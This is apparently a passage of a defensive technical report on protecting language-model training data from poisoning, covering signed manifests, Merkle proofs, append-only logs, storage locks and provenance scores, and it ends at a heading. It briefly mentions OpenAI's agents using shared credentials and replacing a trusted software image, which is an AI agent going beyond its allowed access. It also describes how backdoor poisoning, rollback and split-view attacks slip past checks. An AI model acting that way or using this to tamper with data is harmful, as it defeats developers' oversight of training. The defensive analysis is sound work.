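Before training starts, the training program checks the signature with the developer's public key. It then hashes every document again, compares the results with the manifest, and confirms that no document is missing or extra. If any check fails, the program stops the run, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends in joint guidance with the NSA and other agencies. The guidance also recommends auditing the whole database to find out what changed.

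The check should happen as close to training as possible, because someone could alter a document in between. Hashing text is quick. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash a model of 8.6 gigabytes. If the invented store's documents average 5 kilobytes, the store holds 500 gigabytes, which would take about 25 minutes to hash at that rate.

Checking data while the model trains on it adds more overhead. Gan and Ghodsi tested this on a small image dataset and a small text dataset, in batches of 32. On a CPU, authentication took up 41% of the loading and preparation time for the images and 76% for the text. Their system, Sentry, authenticates the data on the GPU instead, which cut those shares to 13% and 5%. The stored hashes made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger.

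Sentry adds up the hashes as the program reads the documents in random order, then compares the total with the signed value. The total is complete only after the last batch, so Sentry would not detect a mismatch until the model had trained on the altered data. The developer would then have to discard that training.

### Who should hold the key?

A signature is useful only if the people who can edit the data cannot produce it. In the invented store, a small separate team could keep the secret key in a device that signs without revealing the key, and sign only snapshots that someone has approved. The training program needs only the public key to check the signature, but it must get this key from outside the store. Otherwise an attacker could replace the documents, manifest, signature and public key together.

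The joint guidance also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. If the contractor had to sign each relabelled conversation, the signatures would be valid, but they would show whose key was used to approve the changes.

If an unsigned manifest is stored beside the data, anyone who can edit both can change a document and update its hash to match. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) makes a similar point about central registries of hashes, whose administrators can silently rewrite old entries. Signing the manifest prevents this forgery, but an attacker could still delete the manifest and hope that the training program skips the check. The developer should therefore keep a copy where the store's editors cannot write, and the program should stop if the manifest is missing.

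### Proving that one document is present

A publisher might want proof that a certain article is in the snapshot, and the developer might not want to hand over a list of 100 million hashes. A Merkle tree makes a much shorter proof possible. For eight documents, D1 to D8, it looks like this:

```
                      H18  (root)
               /                  \
           H14                      H58
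          /    \                   /    \
       H12      H34             H56      H78
      /  \     /  \            /  \     /  \
    H1   H2  H3   H4         H5   H6  H7   H8
    |    |   |    |          |    |   |    |
    D1   D2  D3   D4         D5   D6  D7   D8
```

H1 is the hash of D1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined, and H14 is the hash of H12 and H34 joined. The root, H18, depends on all eight documents, so the developer needs to sign only the root.

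If the publisher's article is D3, the developer sends three hashes: H4, H12 and H58. The publisher already has D3 and can calculate the rest:

```
H3  = hash(D3)
H34 = hash(H3 + H4)
H14 = hash(H12 + H34)
H18 = hash(H14 + H58)
```

Here the plus sign means joining two hashes end to end. If the result matches the signed root, D3 is in the dataset. If the publisher's copy differs by a single character, all four results change and the proof fails. To fake a proof for a missing document, the developer would have to find other inputs that produce the same root, which is infeasible with a secure hash function.

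Each time the dataset doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. A proof for one of N documents therefore contains at most log₂ N hashes, rounded up. For 100 million documents, that is up to 27 hashes, or 864 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The proof does not show that a model was ever trained on the article. It also reveals a little about the neighbouring document, because it includes that document's hash. If the neighbour were a standard sentence containing a phone number, the publisher could hash the sentence with every possible number until a hash matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each document before hashing it.

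Using the same hash function at every level creates another weakness. An attacker could join H3 and H4 and present the result as a document. Its hash would be H34, so it would fit into a smaller tree with the same root. Ali and Cassioli prevent this in the standard way, by putting a label such as "leaf:" or "node:" in front of everything they hash.

### Finding what changed

A root that doesn't match shows that something has changed, but not what. If the developer has kept the old tree, a program can compare it with the new one from the top down, following only the branches that differ. This finds one altered document among 100 million in 27 steps. Without the old tree or a genuine copy of the data, the developer can't tell which part of the snapshot changed.

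Ali and Cassioli's system hashes every cell of a table separately, so it can identify which cell was changed, such as the label in row 412. It found the changed cell in all 24 trials on tables, though they point out that the design guarantees this. Building the hash tree took 4 to 30 times as long as hashing whole rows, but the tables had only 50 rows and the slowest build took a fifth of a second.

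They suggest using the result to judge how serious an incident is. If a model has already trained on the altered table, two flipped labels might call for minor retraining, while thousands might call for a full investigation. But the number of changes is a risky guide, because a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. It matters more which rows changed and who changed them.

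### When harmless changes fail the check

Any change to a file, even a harmless one, makes it fail its hash check. This strictness protects people who download images from a list of web addresses, some of which may have new, malicious owners. Carlini and colleagues consider this a perfect defense against split-view poisoning, provided that the list itself is trustworthy.

Checking hashes can discard a lot of data. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a 2018 image dataset again in 2023, the check would have rejected 62% of the images that were still online. They also used a measure of image similarity to examine LAION-400M, and found that about 175 million of its 408 million images had changed by April 2022, five months after the dataset's release. They looked at a few thousand of the websites, including those with the most changes, and none seemed malicious.

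A perceptual hash, designed to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image, would save much of this data. COYO-700M includes one for each image. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

The invented store largely avoids the problem because the developer hashes its own saved copies, which website owners cannot recompress. If a copy fails the check, the likely cause is a disk fault or an unrecorded edit. The developer's cleaning programs change documents, though, so each cleaned version needs a new manifest and signature.

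Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could check them. LAION-5B came with hashes too, but each was computed from an image's web address and caption, so an attacker could have replaced the image without changing the hash.

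### Who signs datasets?

Stokes, England and Kane, all at Microsoft, designed VAMP by adapting a system for authenticating news photos and videos. A VAMP manifest ties a dataset's contents and labels to its metadata. It can hold one hash for a whole file or separate hashes for smaller pieces, including training batches. The manifest for a dataset derived from another can link to the original's manifest. The team built VAMP as a web service, but for performance figures they cite tests of the earlier system on long videos, which are little help in estimating VAMP's speed on training data.

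VAMP's developers hoped it would shape the standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that develops signed records of where media files come from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* draws on their work. It recommends one signed record for a dataset stored in a single file, or a top-level record listing the location and hash of each file in a larger dataset. C2PA (2026) released version 2.3 of its general specification in January, so the standard is still being developed. The group's sample dataset contains just three videos, so it isn't evidence that anyone uses the standard for a large collection of text.

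In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), Berghoff, who works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed a signed hash tree that covers the data, the model's starting weights, the training settings and the order in which the model reads the examples. Someone else could then repeat the training and compare the results. The proposal was a design, not a system in use.

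Signing is much further along for finished models than for datasets. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes an open standard in which one signature covers a list of files and their hashes. It works with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a system that ties a signature to the signer's login identity. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle have integrated the standard. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) confirms that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but notes that enforcing signature checks at download is still manual.

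The same standard can cover datasets, but adoption seems to be well behind. Google (2025) described signed datasets as a future goal in April 2025, and speakers at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, presented a way to include datasets in the same manifest as a model. As of 2026, several public image datasets come with unsigned hashes. Developers can sign a training dataset with existing tools, but public examples of signed training data for large language models are hard to find. Some developers may sign theirs privately, since a signature doesn't need to be public if only the company's own training program checks it.

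### Poison with a valid signature

Stokes and colleagues present VAMP as a way to prevent poisoning, and write that a system's integrity "is assured" once its data, software and model pass the hash checks. But the checks detect only changes made after signing. If the crawl already contained 250 poisoned web pages when the developer signed the snapshot, those pages would pass the check before every training run. Berghoff is clearer about this limit and says developers still need other methods to find malicious data.

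A valid signature may also belong to the wrong person, because anyone can create a key pair and sign a dataset. Ali and Cassioli keep their root hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record where any user can register any hash. Anyone checking a dataset must therefore get the real owner's address from another source, such as the organisation's website. With the OMS software, Sigstore users similarly specify whose signature they expect.

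Even this precaution fails if someone steals the right key. VAMP, Sentry, and Ali and Cassioli's work all assume that signing keys are safe. Ayrey found working credentials in public datasets, which suggests that people often fail to protect keys, although most of these were for accessing accounts and services, not for signing. An owner who discovers a theft can revoke the key, but this casts doubt on everything the key signed unless an independent record shows which signatures came before the theft. If two people had to sign with separate keys, stealing one key would not be enough.

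### What the signature leaves out

Attackers can also change whatever the signature doesn't cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers who publish models commonly sign the weights but not the accompanying templates and settings files. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature before use would block the attack, but this is rare on open model platforms.

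In the invented store, the equivalent mistake would be to sign the documents but not their quality scores. Someone could then raise a poisoned page's score, and every document would still match its hash. C2PA warns that an attacker could also poison a model by changing the order of the examples or their split between training and testing. The manifest should therefore include the scores and the order, or the settings that determine them.

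A signature on the original data also does not cover a cleaned version. Suppose a publisher signs the original text of a book in the licensed archive. If a program strips out the page numbers, the hash changes and the publisher's signature does not match the new text. The developer can sign the cleaned text, but this shows only that the developer approved it. It does not show that the program removed only the page numbers and left the rest unchanged.

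In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied the same problem in compressed language models, which outsiders often make from a signed original. To confirm that a compressed model is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded all the details needed to do this. In four of them, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tried matched exactly.

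A developer could check data cleaning by recording the program's exact version and settings, then running it again on the signed originals. This should work well for simple rules. A filter that uses a neural network might be harder to repeat, because small numerical differences between computers could push a page's score across the threshold.

### An old version in place of the new one

Suppose the developer found poisoned pages in version 12 of the snapshot and removed them from version 13. An attacker with write access could put back version 12 along with its original manifest. Every hash would match and the signature would be valid, because the developer did sign that version.

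The training program can detect the switch only if it gets the expected version number, 13, from a source outside the store. A date in the manifest is not enough, because it doesn't show whether a newer version exists. Stokes and colleagues add that a signature's date normally depends on the signer's own clock, which an attacker might set wrongly. They therefore also record each manifest in a ledger, which preserves the order of publication.

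## What does an append-only, versioned store add?

A hash check compares a snapshot with its signed manifest. If the contractor's 300 relabelled refusals were already in version 14 when somebody signed it, version 14 will pass the check before every training run. To find the changes, the developer needs version 13, where those conversations still have their old labels.

An append-only store accepts new entries but does not let anyone overwrite or delete old ones, so version 13 is still there to compare. If the store also records the time and account for each change, the developer can see when the labels changed and which account changed them, then restore the old ones. Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping such a record and having a plan to go back to earlier versions of both the data and the model. The model needs its own versions because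 correcting the labels doesn't fix a model already trained on the wrong ones.

### Storing each document once

In an ordinary folder, anyone with write access can change a file's contents and keep its name. Content-addressed storage names each file by the hash of its contents, so an edited document gets a new name and the original stays in place. Someone with direct access to the disks could still overwrite the original, but any program could detect this by hashing the file again and comparing the result with its name.

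A snapshot then needs only a manifest that lists names. If a document is the same in versions 1 and 2, both manifests point to the same stored copy. HP's *Data Integrity for Version Control System of Machine Learning Entities* (2021) outlines a system that combines hash-based storage with metadata in Merkle trees.

Sharing copies makes history cheap. If S is the size of one version, c the share of the data that changes each time and n the number of versions, then:

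total = S × (1 + c × (n − 1))

Suppose a store takes up 500 gigabytes and 1% of it changes with each version. If each new version saves only the changes, it adds 5 gigabytes, so 100 versions take up 995 gigabytes, about twice the space of one version. A hundred full copies would take up 50,000 gigabytes.

The hashes of 100 million documents take up 3.2 gigabytes, so 100 complete manifests would add 320 gigabytes of storage. The developer can avoid most of that by saving one full manifest and then only the changes, which take up about 40 megabytes per version.

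How the developer packs the documents matters much more. Training data often sits in large files that each contain many documents. With files of 1 gigabyte, the invented store would have 500 files of 200,000 documents each. If the million changed documents were spread evenly, every file would contain about 2,000 of them, and a tool that hashes whole files would save all 500 files again for every version. To avoid this, the developer has to hash single documents or small blocks. Some versions will still take a lot of storage, such as one made with a new text extraction program that changes nearly every page.

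### A log that nobody can secretly rewrite

Comparing two manifests shows which documents changed, but not who changed them. For that, the developer needs a log. The entry for one of the contractor's changes might look like this:

```
entry:      112,211,870
time:       3 November 2026, 14:02
account:    contractor-17
document:   conversation 8,204,113
change:     "good answer" -> "bad answer"
old hash:   5e1c...
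new hash:   b07a...
signature:  made with contractor-17's key
```

Anyone who later corrects the label adds a new entry and leaves the original unchanged. But an administrator who controls an ordinary log could delete the original. To make such a deletion detectable, the developer can arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, sign its root and give each new root to people outside the administrator's control. Those people can then ask for a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log still contains every entry in an older one, unaltered and in the same order.

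*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in the site's name. The same logging method would work for any kind of data.

Suppose the log had three entries on Monday and seven on Friday:

```
Monday                 Friday

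    R3                           R7
   /  \                    /           \
 H12   H3               H14             H57
 / \                   /    \          /   \
H1  H2              H12      H34     H56    H7
                    / \      / \     / \
                   H1  H2   H3  H4  H5  H6
```

An auditor has kept Monday's root, R3, and now receives Friday's root, R7. The operator proves that the first three entries are unchanged by sending four hashes: H3, H4, H12 and H57. The auditor uses them to calculate both roots:

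```
Monday:   hash(H12 + H3)    must equal R3

Friday:   H34 = hash(H3 + H4)
          H14 = hash(H12 + H34)
          hash(H14 + H57)   must equal R7
```

Both calculations use the same H12 and H3. If the operator had rewritten entry 2 on Wednesday, Friday's tree would contain a different H12. The old H12 would then give the wrong root for Friday, and the new one would give the wrong root for Monday.

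The proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. After 100 versions, the invented store's log would have 199 million entries, with 100 million for the original documents and one million for each of the 99 later versions. A proof would need at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

The proof covers only the log. If someone edits a stored file without making an entry, the log stays consistent, so the training program must also compare the files with the logged hashes. The log doesn't prevent bad entries either. Laurie and colleagues make the same point about certificate logs, which don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate but let the affected website's owner discover it.

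### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, giving the training program one that includes the contractor's 300 changes and the auditor one that omits them. Both logs would pass every consistency proof, because the operator would have rewritten neither. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this attack, called a split view, defeats their auditing method, and say that users must therefore trust the log's operator.

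One remedy is to have outsiders, called witnesses, sign the roots. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. One witness is enough to show that a log is append-only. But an operator could show different histories to different witnesses, so readers should accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

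Suppose a root needs signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting histories could then both qualify if one dishonest witness signed both. If a root needs four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both histories, because any two groups of four share at least three members. But then nobody can use a new root while two witnesses are offline.

The training program should refuse any root without enough signatures. If auditors only compare roots afterwards, they may not discover a split view until the model has trained on the altered data.

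Witnesses see only hashes, so a developer could use outside firms as witnesses without showing them the data. This also means a witness cannot tell whether a document is poisoned, so somebody else has to check the contents.

Existing witness networks mostly protect software. transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but one group, TrustFabric, operates the whole network, so the devices are less independent than 15 separately run ones would be. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes what might be a closer model for an AI developer. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, audits WhatsApp's log of the keys that protect users' messages. Among other things, it checks that the log's updates are unique and in order.

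### Locks on old versions

A log can show that somebody deleted version 13, but it cannot restore the old labels. Write-once storage can preserve them, because it blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file before a set date. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer it, with different rules about who can override the lock.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for locking files. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete locked files early. Amazon's web console includes the override instruction by default, so an administrator with that permission can delete a locked file without an extra step. In compliance mode, nobody can delete a locked file early except by deleting the AWS account. Customers can also place a legal hold, which has no end date, but any user with the relevant permission can remove it.

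Google's lock applies to a whole bucket. Once a customer locks the bucket's retention policy, Google Cloud will not delete the bucket until every file in it has been there for the full retention period. Google Cloud also blocks deletion of the project that contains the bucket, but customers can remove that block. Microsoft lets customers extend a locked policy but never shorten it, whereas an administrator can shorten or remove an unlocked one. Microsoft also will not delete a storage account while any container in it has a locked time-based policy.

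AWS notes that even when a file is strictly locked, users can still add a new version of it, or a "delete marker" that makes it appear to be gone. A training program that requested the file by name would then get the attacker's version or nothing, although the original was still intact. The program should request an exact version and check its hash.

The lock also has to last until someone discovers the tampering. The link that exposed Microsoft's research files worked for nearly three years. If an intruder had used such a link to alter training data in the first month, a 90-day lock on the clean version would have expired long before anyone looked for the change.

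Many popular versioning tools have no such lock of their own. DVC (Data Version Control) records a dataset's hashes in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, and keeps the data in ordinary storage. By default it uses MD5, the older and weaker hash function. Delta Lake, a format for large tables, lets users query earlier versions of a table, a feature called "time travel". But its clean-up command permanently deletes files that the current table has not used for a set period, one week by default. Hugging Face keeps each dataset's history in Git, but the owner can merge all the past versions into one or delete the dataset.

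| Tool | What happens to old versions | Who can destroy them early |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | Hashes stay in Git, data in separate storage | Anyone who can delete from that storage |
| Delta Lake | Old files stay until a clean-up | Anyone who can run the clean-up or delete the files |
| Hugging Face datasets | Git keeps the history | The dataset's owner |
| AWS, governance mode | The lock blocks most users | Users with the override permission |
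| AWS, compliance mode | The lock blocks every user | Only someone who can delete the AWS account |
| Google Cloud, locked bucket | The lock blocks every user | Possibly someone who can unblock and delete the project |
| Microsoft Azure, locked policy | The lock blocks every user | Nobody, even by trying to delete the storage account |

A developer can put a versioning tool's files in locked storage. Delta Lake's clean-up command, for example, could not then remove a protected version until its lock expired.

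### Approval by two people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend using write-once storage and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. They also recommend keeping copies in distant locations, rehashing the data regularly, and logging every filter and transformation. Extra copies help most if different administrators control them. If one person can write to all the copies, the copies protect against a fire or a disk fault but not against that person.

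A second reviewer can be very effective when there are few changes. Someone who saw that one contractor had changed 300 answers from good to bad, all of them refusals to help with fraud, would probably ask why. But if those 300 were mixed into a version with a million changes and the reviewer checked 1,000 at random, the reviewer would have about a 26% chance of seeing any of them. It makes more sense to group the changes by account and type, then ask people to approve the sensitive groups, such as deletions and new labels on fine-tuning data.

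The two approvers also need separate accounts. OpenAI's agents used shared credentials to install software, and an agent or employee with access to a shared approval account could approve their own work. The two-approver rule should also apply to senior executives, because a second approval adds little if one person can order an exception.

### How a versioned store can still fail

Most stores have a movable label such as "latest" that points to the version people should use. An attacker who moves it back to an older, poisoned version changes what the next training run reads without altering any stored files. OpenAI's agents exploited a similar weakness when they replaced a trusted software image. Hugging Face users also face this danger because its software loads the newest version of a dataset unless they specify another. A training run should therefore identify its data by the root hash.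 Moving a label should require two approvals and leave an entry in the log.

An append-only store also preserves poisoned data. If the crawler collected 250 malicious pages for version 3 and the developer discovered them in version 40, versions 3 through 40 would all contain them. Returning to version 2 would remove them, but it would also undo 38 rounds of ordinary additions and corrections. It is usually better to leave the pages out of version 41 and use the history to find every model trained on the affected versions. The locks may keep the malicious pages in storage for years, so the training program must also check a list of withdrawn versions and refuse to read them.

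Old versions also give a thief more to steal, and may contain the records that the developer most wanted to remove. If the developer deleted 5,000 conversations with bank details between versions 19 and 20, a thief who had both manifests could compare them to list those conversations. The developer can reduce this risk by letting only a few people read old versions, since most training runs need only the current one. Deleting the old copies would be safer, but a retention lock prevents that, even when a user has a legal right to have the data erased.

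### The May 2025 guidance

In May 2025, the NSA published joint guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a signed, append-only database for training data "where feasible", and allows exceptions because organisations may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. If someone permanently edits an item, for example by cropping a picture, the result should be added as a new, signed entry with a note of the change.

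The training program should check the database's certificate each time it opens the database for a run, and a failed check should stop the training and lead to an audit. The stated aim is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". A certificate check alone does not achieve this if the database's administrator also controls the signing key. The guidance also does not explain how to detect two conflicting histories.

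The rest of the guidance covers encryption, access controls and secure erasure of old drives, and recommends digital signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. It also suggests that buyers of datasets consider demanding a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. Such a certificate would help against known poisoned data, but it could not rule out poisoning that nobody has found.

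For web crawls, the agencies suggest trusting material only when many websites have matching content. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, which is harder for an attacker to arrange. This would also discard most original material, because pages found on only one site would fail the test. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot vet it properly, and concede that filtering it is "a best-effort endeavor".

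The guidance's suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks doubtful. Extra clean text did not stop a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, published later that year, and it made one stronger in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

The guidance is advisory and mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government agencies and defence contractors. A hospital with a few thousand fine-tuning examples could follow most of it with existing tools. A developer that trains on trillions of tokens could manage the signatures and storage but could not have people verify all the content.

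### What the EU requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data (data poisoning). The same paragraph covers attacks on confidentiality. It does not prescribe hashes, append-only logs or locks, so a provider could try to meet the requirement in other ways.

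The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

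The chatbot in the worked example would not automatically count as high-risk. The most powerful general-purpose models come under Article 55 instead, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses separately. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but does not mention data poisoning. If another company built a recruitment tool on the chatbot, it would have to meet the poisoning duty for that tool, even if it had never seen the chatbot's training data.

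### What developers disclose

*BatchWeave* and Ling 2.0, for example, describe versioning data or processing code. Versioning is useful even without a security threat, because researchers need to repeat experiments on the same data.

There is much less public evidence of retention locks, outside witnesses or two-person approval for training data. The training summaries OpenAI and Anthropic publish mainly describe where the data came from. Companies may have stronger controls than they disclose, since details of a security system can help an attacker.

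Banerjee and Aarne argue that many of these measures slow work down and that this "friction" prevents companies from adopting them. They give no figures for the delay or for how many companies use each measure. Storage cost is probably not the main obstacle if 100 versions can fit in twice the space of one. Researchers who change their datasets several times a day may object more to waiting for a colleague to approve each change.

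## How is a provenance score computed, and does it work?

A provenance score is a number computed from a versioned store's records of a document's origin and history. It determines how far training relies on that document. Developers have good reason to look beyond the text itself, because poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer* survived 11 defences that worked on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. But an attacker who can write harmless-looking text may still be unable to get it into a licensed newspaper archive.

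### What goes into a score

A developer could score the password tutorial in the invented store's web crawl on five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the developer might find | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source identity | The page came from a well-known programming blog | The blog may have a new owner |
| Signature status | The developer signed the saved copy, but the blogger signed nothing | A signature does not show that the text is true |
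| History of edits | Only the cleaning program has changed the page | The store has no record of edits before the crawl |
| Agreement with other sources | Nine other sites give the same advice | They may have copied one another |
| Past quality | Reviewers accepted 48 of the blog's last 50 pages | An attacker can publish good pages first |

RAND's *Data Provenance* adds citation counts and institutional affiliation to the list. It relies largely on companies' web pages and gives no figures on how well any of these signals predicts bad data.

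The developer also has to decide how to use the score. The strictest choice is to exclude every document below a threshold. Down-weighting keeps a document but reduces its influence, for example by including it in fewer training runs. The developer can also send low-scoring documents to human reviewers, but if 1% of the invented store scored low, the reviewers would have a million documents to read. Another option is to keep everything and label each document with its source, so that the model may learn to treat sources differently.

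### Training with and without each source

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed testing each data source by leaving it out of training (*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*). The developer groups the data by some feature of its origin, such as the device or account that supplied it. For each group, a program trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on all of it except that group, then tests both on a small set of trusted examples. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, the program removes the group.

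They also designed a version for developers who have no trusted examples. This version tests the models on held-back untrusted data, but removes the suspected group from the test data as well as the training data. In a small simulation, the researchers added 30 poisoned points to a dataset and split it at random into training and test halves. Removing the poison from the training half made the model better, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the test half still contained wrong answers from the same source. When the researchers removed those too, the measured accuracy rose to 93%.

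The main experiments used simple classifiers and simulated devices, some of which sent only poisoned data. In one, with 1,000 training points, the method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and came close to perfect detection with 280. When each device supplied 50 points, the method lowered average accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4% with 10% of the devices compromised, but raised it from 62.1% to 72.8% with 20% compromised. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the trusted set was normally as large as the training set, which is unrealistic for a store of 100 million documents.

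A more serious problem is that Baracaldo and colleagues assume the attacker wants to make the model less accurate. A backdoor has little effect on accuracy until its trigger appears. Leaving out the poisoned source would therefore not improve the test result, so the source would stay in the training data.

The number of training runs is another obstacle. Testing the invented store's three sources would take about four, but testing every website in the crawl could take millions. A developer would have to run these tests on small models, and the poison might not affect them as it would the large one.

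### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source a weight instead of simply keeping or removing it. Their method also starts with a small trusted set. If h is a model and αᵢ is the weight of source i, training minimises this weighted loss:

weighted loss(h) = Σ αᵢ × (average loss of h on source i)

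The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. To choose them, the method measures each source's discrepancy from the trusted set:

dᵢ = the largest value, over all models h, of |average loss of h on source i − average loss of h on the trusted set|

Suppose the loss is the share of answers a model gets wrong. If some model gets 10% wrong on the trusted set and 40% wrong on the conversations, the discrepancy of the conversations is at least 0.30. Nobody can try every possible model to find the largest gap, so for yes-or-no questions Konstantinov and Lampert reverse the labels in one of the two datasets and train a classifier on both together. If the classifier does well on this mixture, it is right about one dataset and wrong about the other, so the discrepancy is large.

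If mᵢ is the number of examples from source i, the method chooses the weights that minimise:

Σ αᵢ × dᵢ + λ × √(Σ αᵢ² / mᵢ)

The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second favours using plenty of data, and is smallest when each source's weight matches its share of the examples. The developer balances the two with λ, which Konstantinov and Lampert choose by testing different values on the trusted data.

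For the invented store, assume discrepancies of 0.05 for the archive, 0.10 for the crawl and 0.30 for the conversations. The weights would then be:

| λ | Archive | Crawl | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 350 | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 73% | 2% |
| Extremely large | 20% | 70% | 10% |

In the last row, every document has equal weight, as if the developer had merged the sources. At λ = 1,000, the conversations have no influence, and each archive document counts about 1.5 times as much as in the merged data.

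In one test, Konstantinov and Lampert trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They had 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. The weighted method misclassified 28.9% of reviews, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews merged together.

The gains were clearer in a second test, which used one trusted group of 500 animal pictures and 59 other groups. The researchers corrupted some of these groups, for example by blurring the pictures or shuffling the labels. With 50 groups corrupted, the method did significantly better than merging everything in 468 of 510 comparisons, and never significantly worse. However, the corruption was crude, and none of it was designed to evade the method.

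A few poisoned pages in a large source would hardly affect its weight. If an attacker replaced 250 of the 70 million crawled pages, no model's error rate on the crawl could change by more than about 0.000004, so the discrepancy could not either. The developer could measure each website separately, but a large language model is flexible enough to tell almost any two websites apart, so unpoisoned sites might have high discrepancies too. The method also gives clean data a low weight if it reads differently from the trusted set, as conversations would if the trusted set were made up of newspaper articles.

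### Adding the signals together

Other systems combine several signals in a formula with fixed weights. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, use such a formula for retrieval, in which a program looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to a model that has already been trained:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The provenance score is 1.0 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one marked as poisoned. Consistency measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the score from the search program. The system drops any document whose trust score is below 0.35.

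The table applies the formula to documents from the invented store, with made-up values for consistency and relevance. In this example, the developer gives conversations the lowest provenance value because anyone with an account can write them.

| Document | Provenance | Consistency | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive article | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary crawled page | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.575 |
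| Conversation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.305 |
| Poisoned crawled page | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.650 |

The system would drop the honest conversation and rank the poisoned page above the ordinary one. An attacker can raise a page's relevance score by writing about the expected question, and its consistency score by planting several pages that repeat one another. A document from an approved source scores at least 0.45 from provenance alone, so the formula can never drop it. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee for clean documents, but it protects a poisoned archive article equally well.

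The result also depends on the weights. With three equal weights, the conversation would score 0.367 and stay in. Mohanty and colleagues gave provenance the most weight because they consider a correct source label the strongest signal, and relevance the least because attackers can control it. Those reasons are sensible, but they do not explain why the provenance weight should be 0.45 rather than 0.40 or 0.60.

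The tests give little support to the trust score. The full system, which also screens each document's text and compares answers from three models, cut the success rate of a published attack from 79% to 1% on one set of questions. The text screen accounted for nearly all of that reduction. When the attacker stopped copying the target question into the poisoned documents, all 500 passed the screen. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence.

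The trust score failed here even though the researchers had tagged the poisoned documents as poisoned, which gave them a provenance value of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents. This advantage was unrealistic because, as the researchers acknowledge, a developer who could apply such tags would already have solved the problem.

The consistency signal can also start to favour the attacker, because poisoned documents written to support one false claim can resemble one another more than honest documents do. Mohanty and colleagues expected the signal to favour the attacker once more than half of the retrieved documents were poisoned. On their three document collections, this happened at 21%, 25% and 56%.

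### Provenance weighting in an agent's memory

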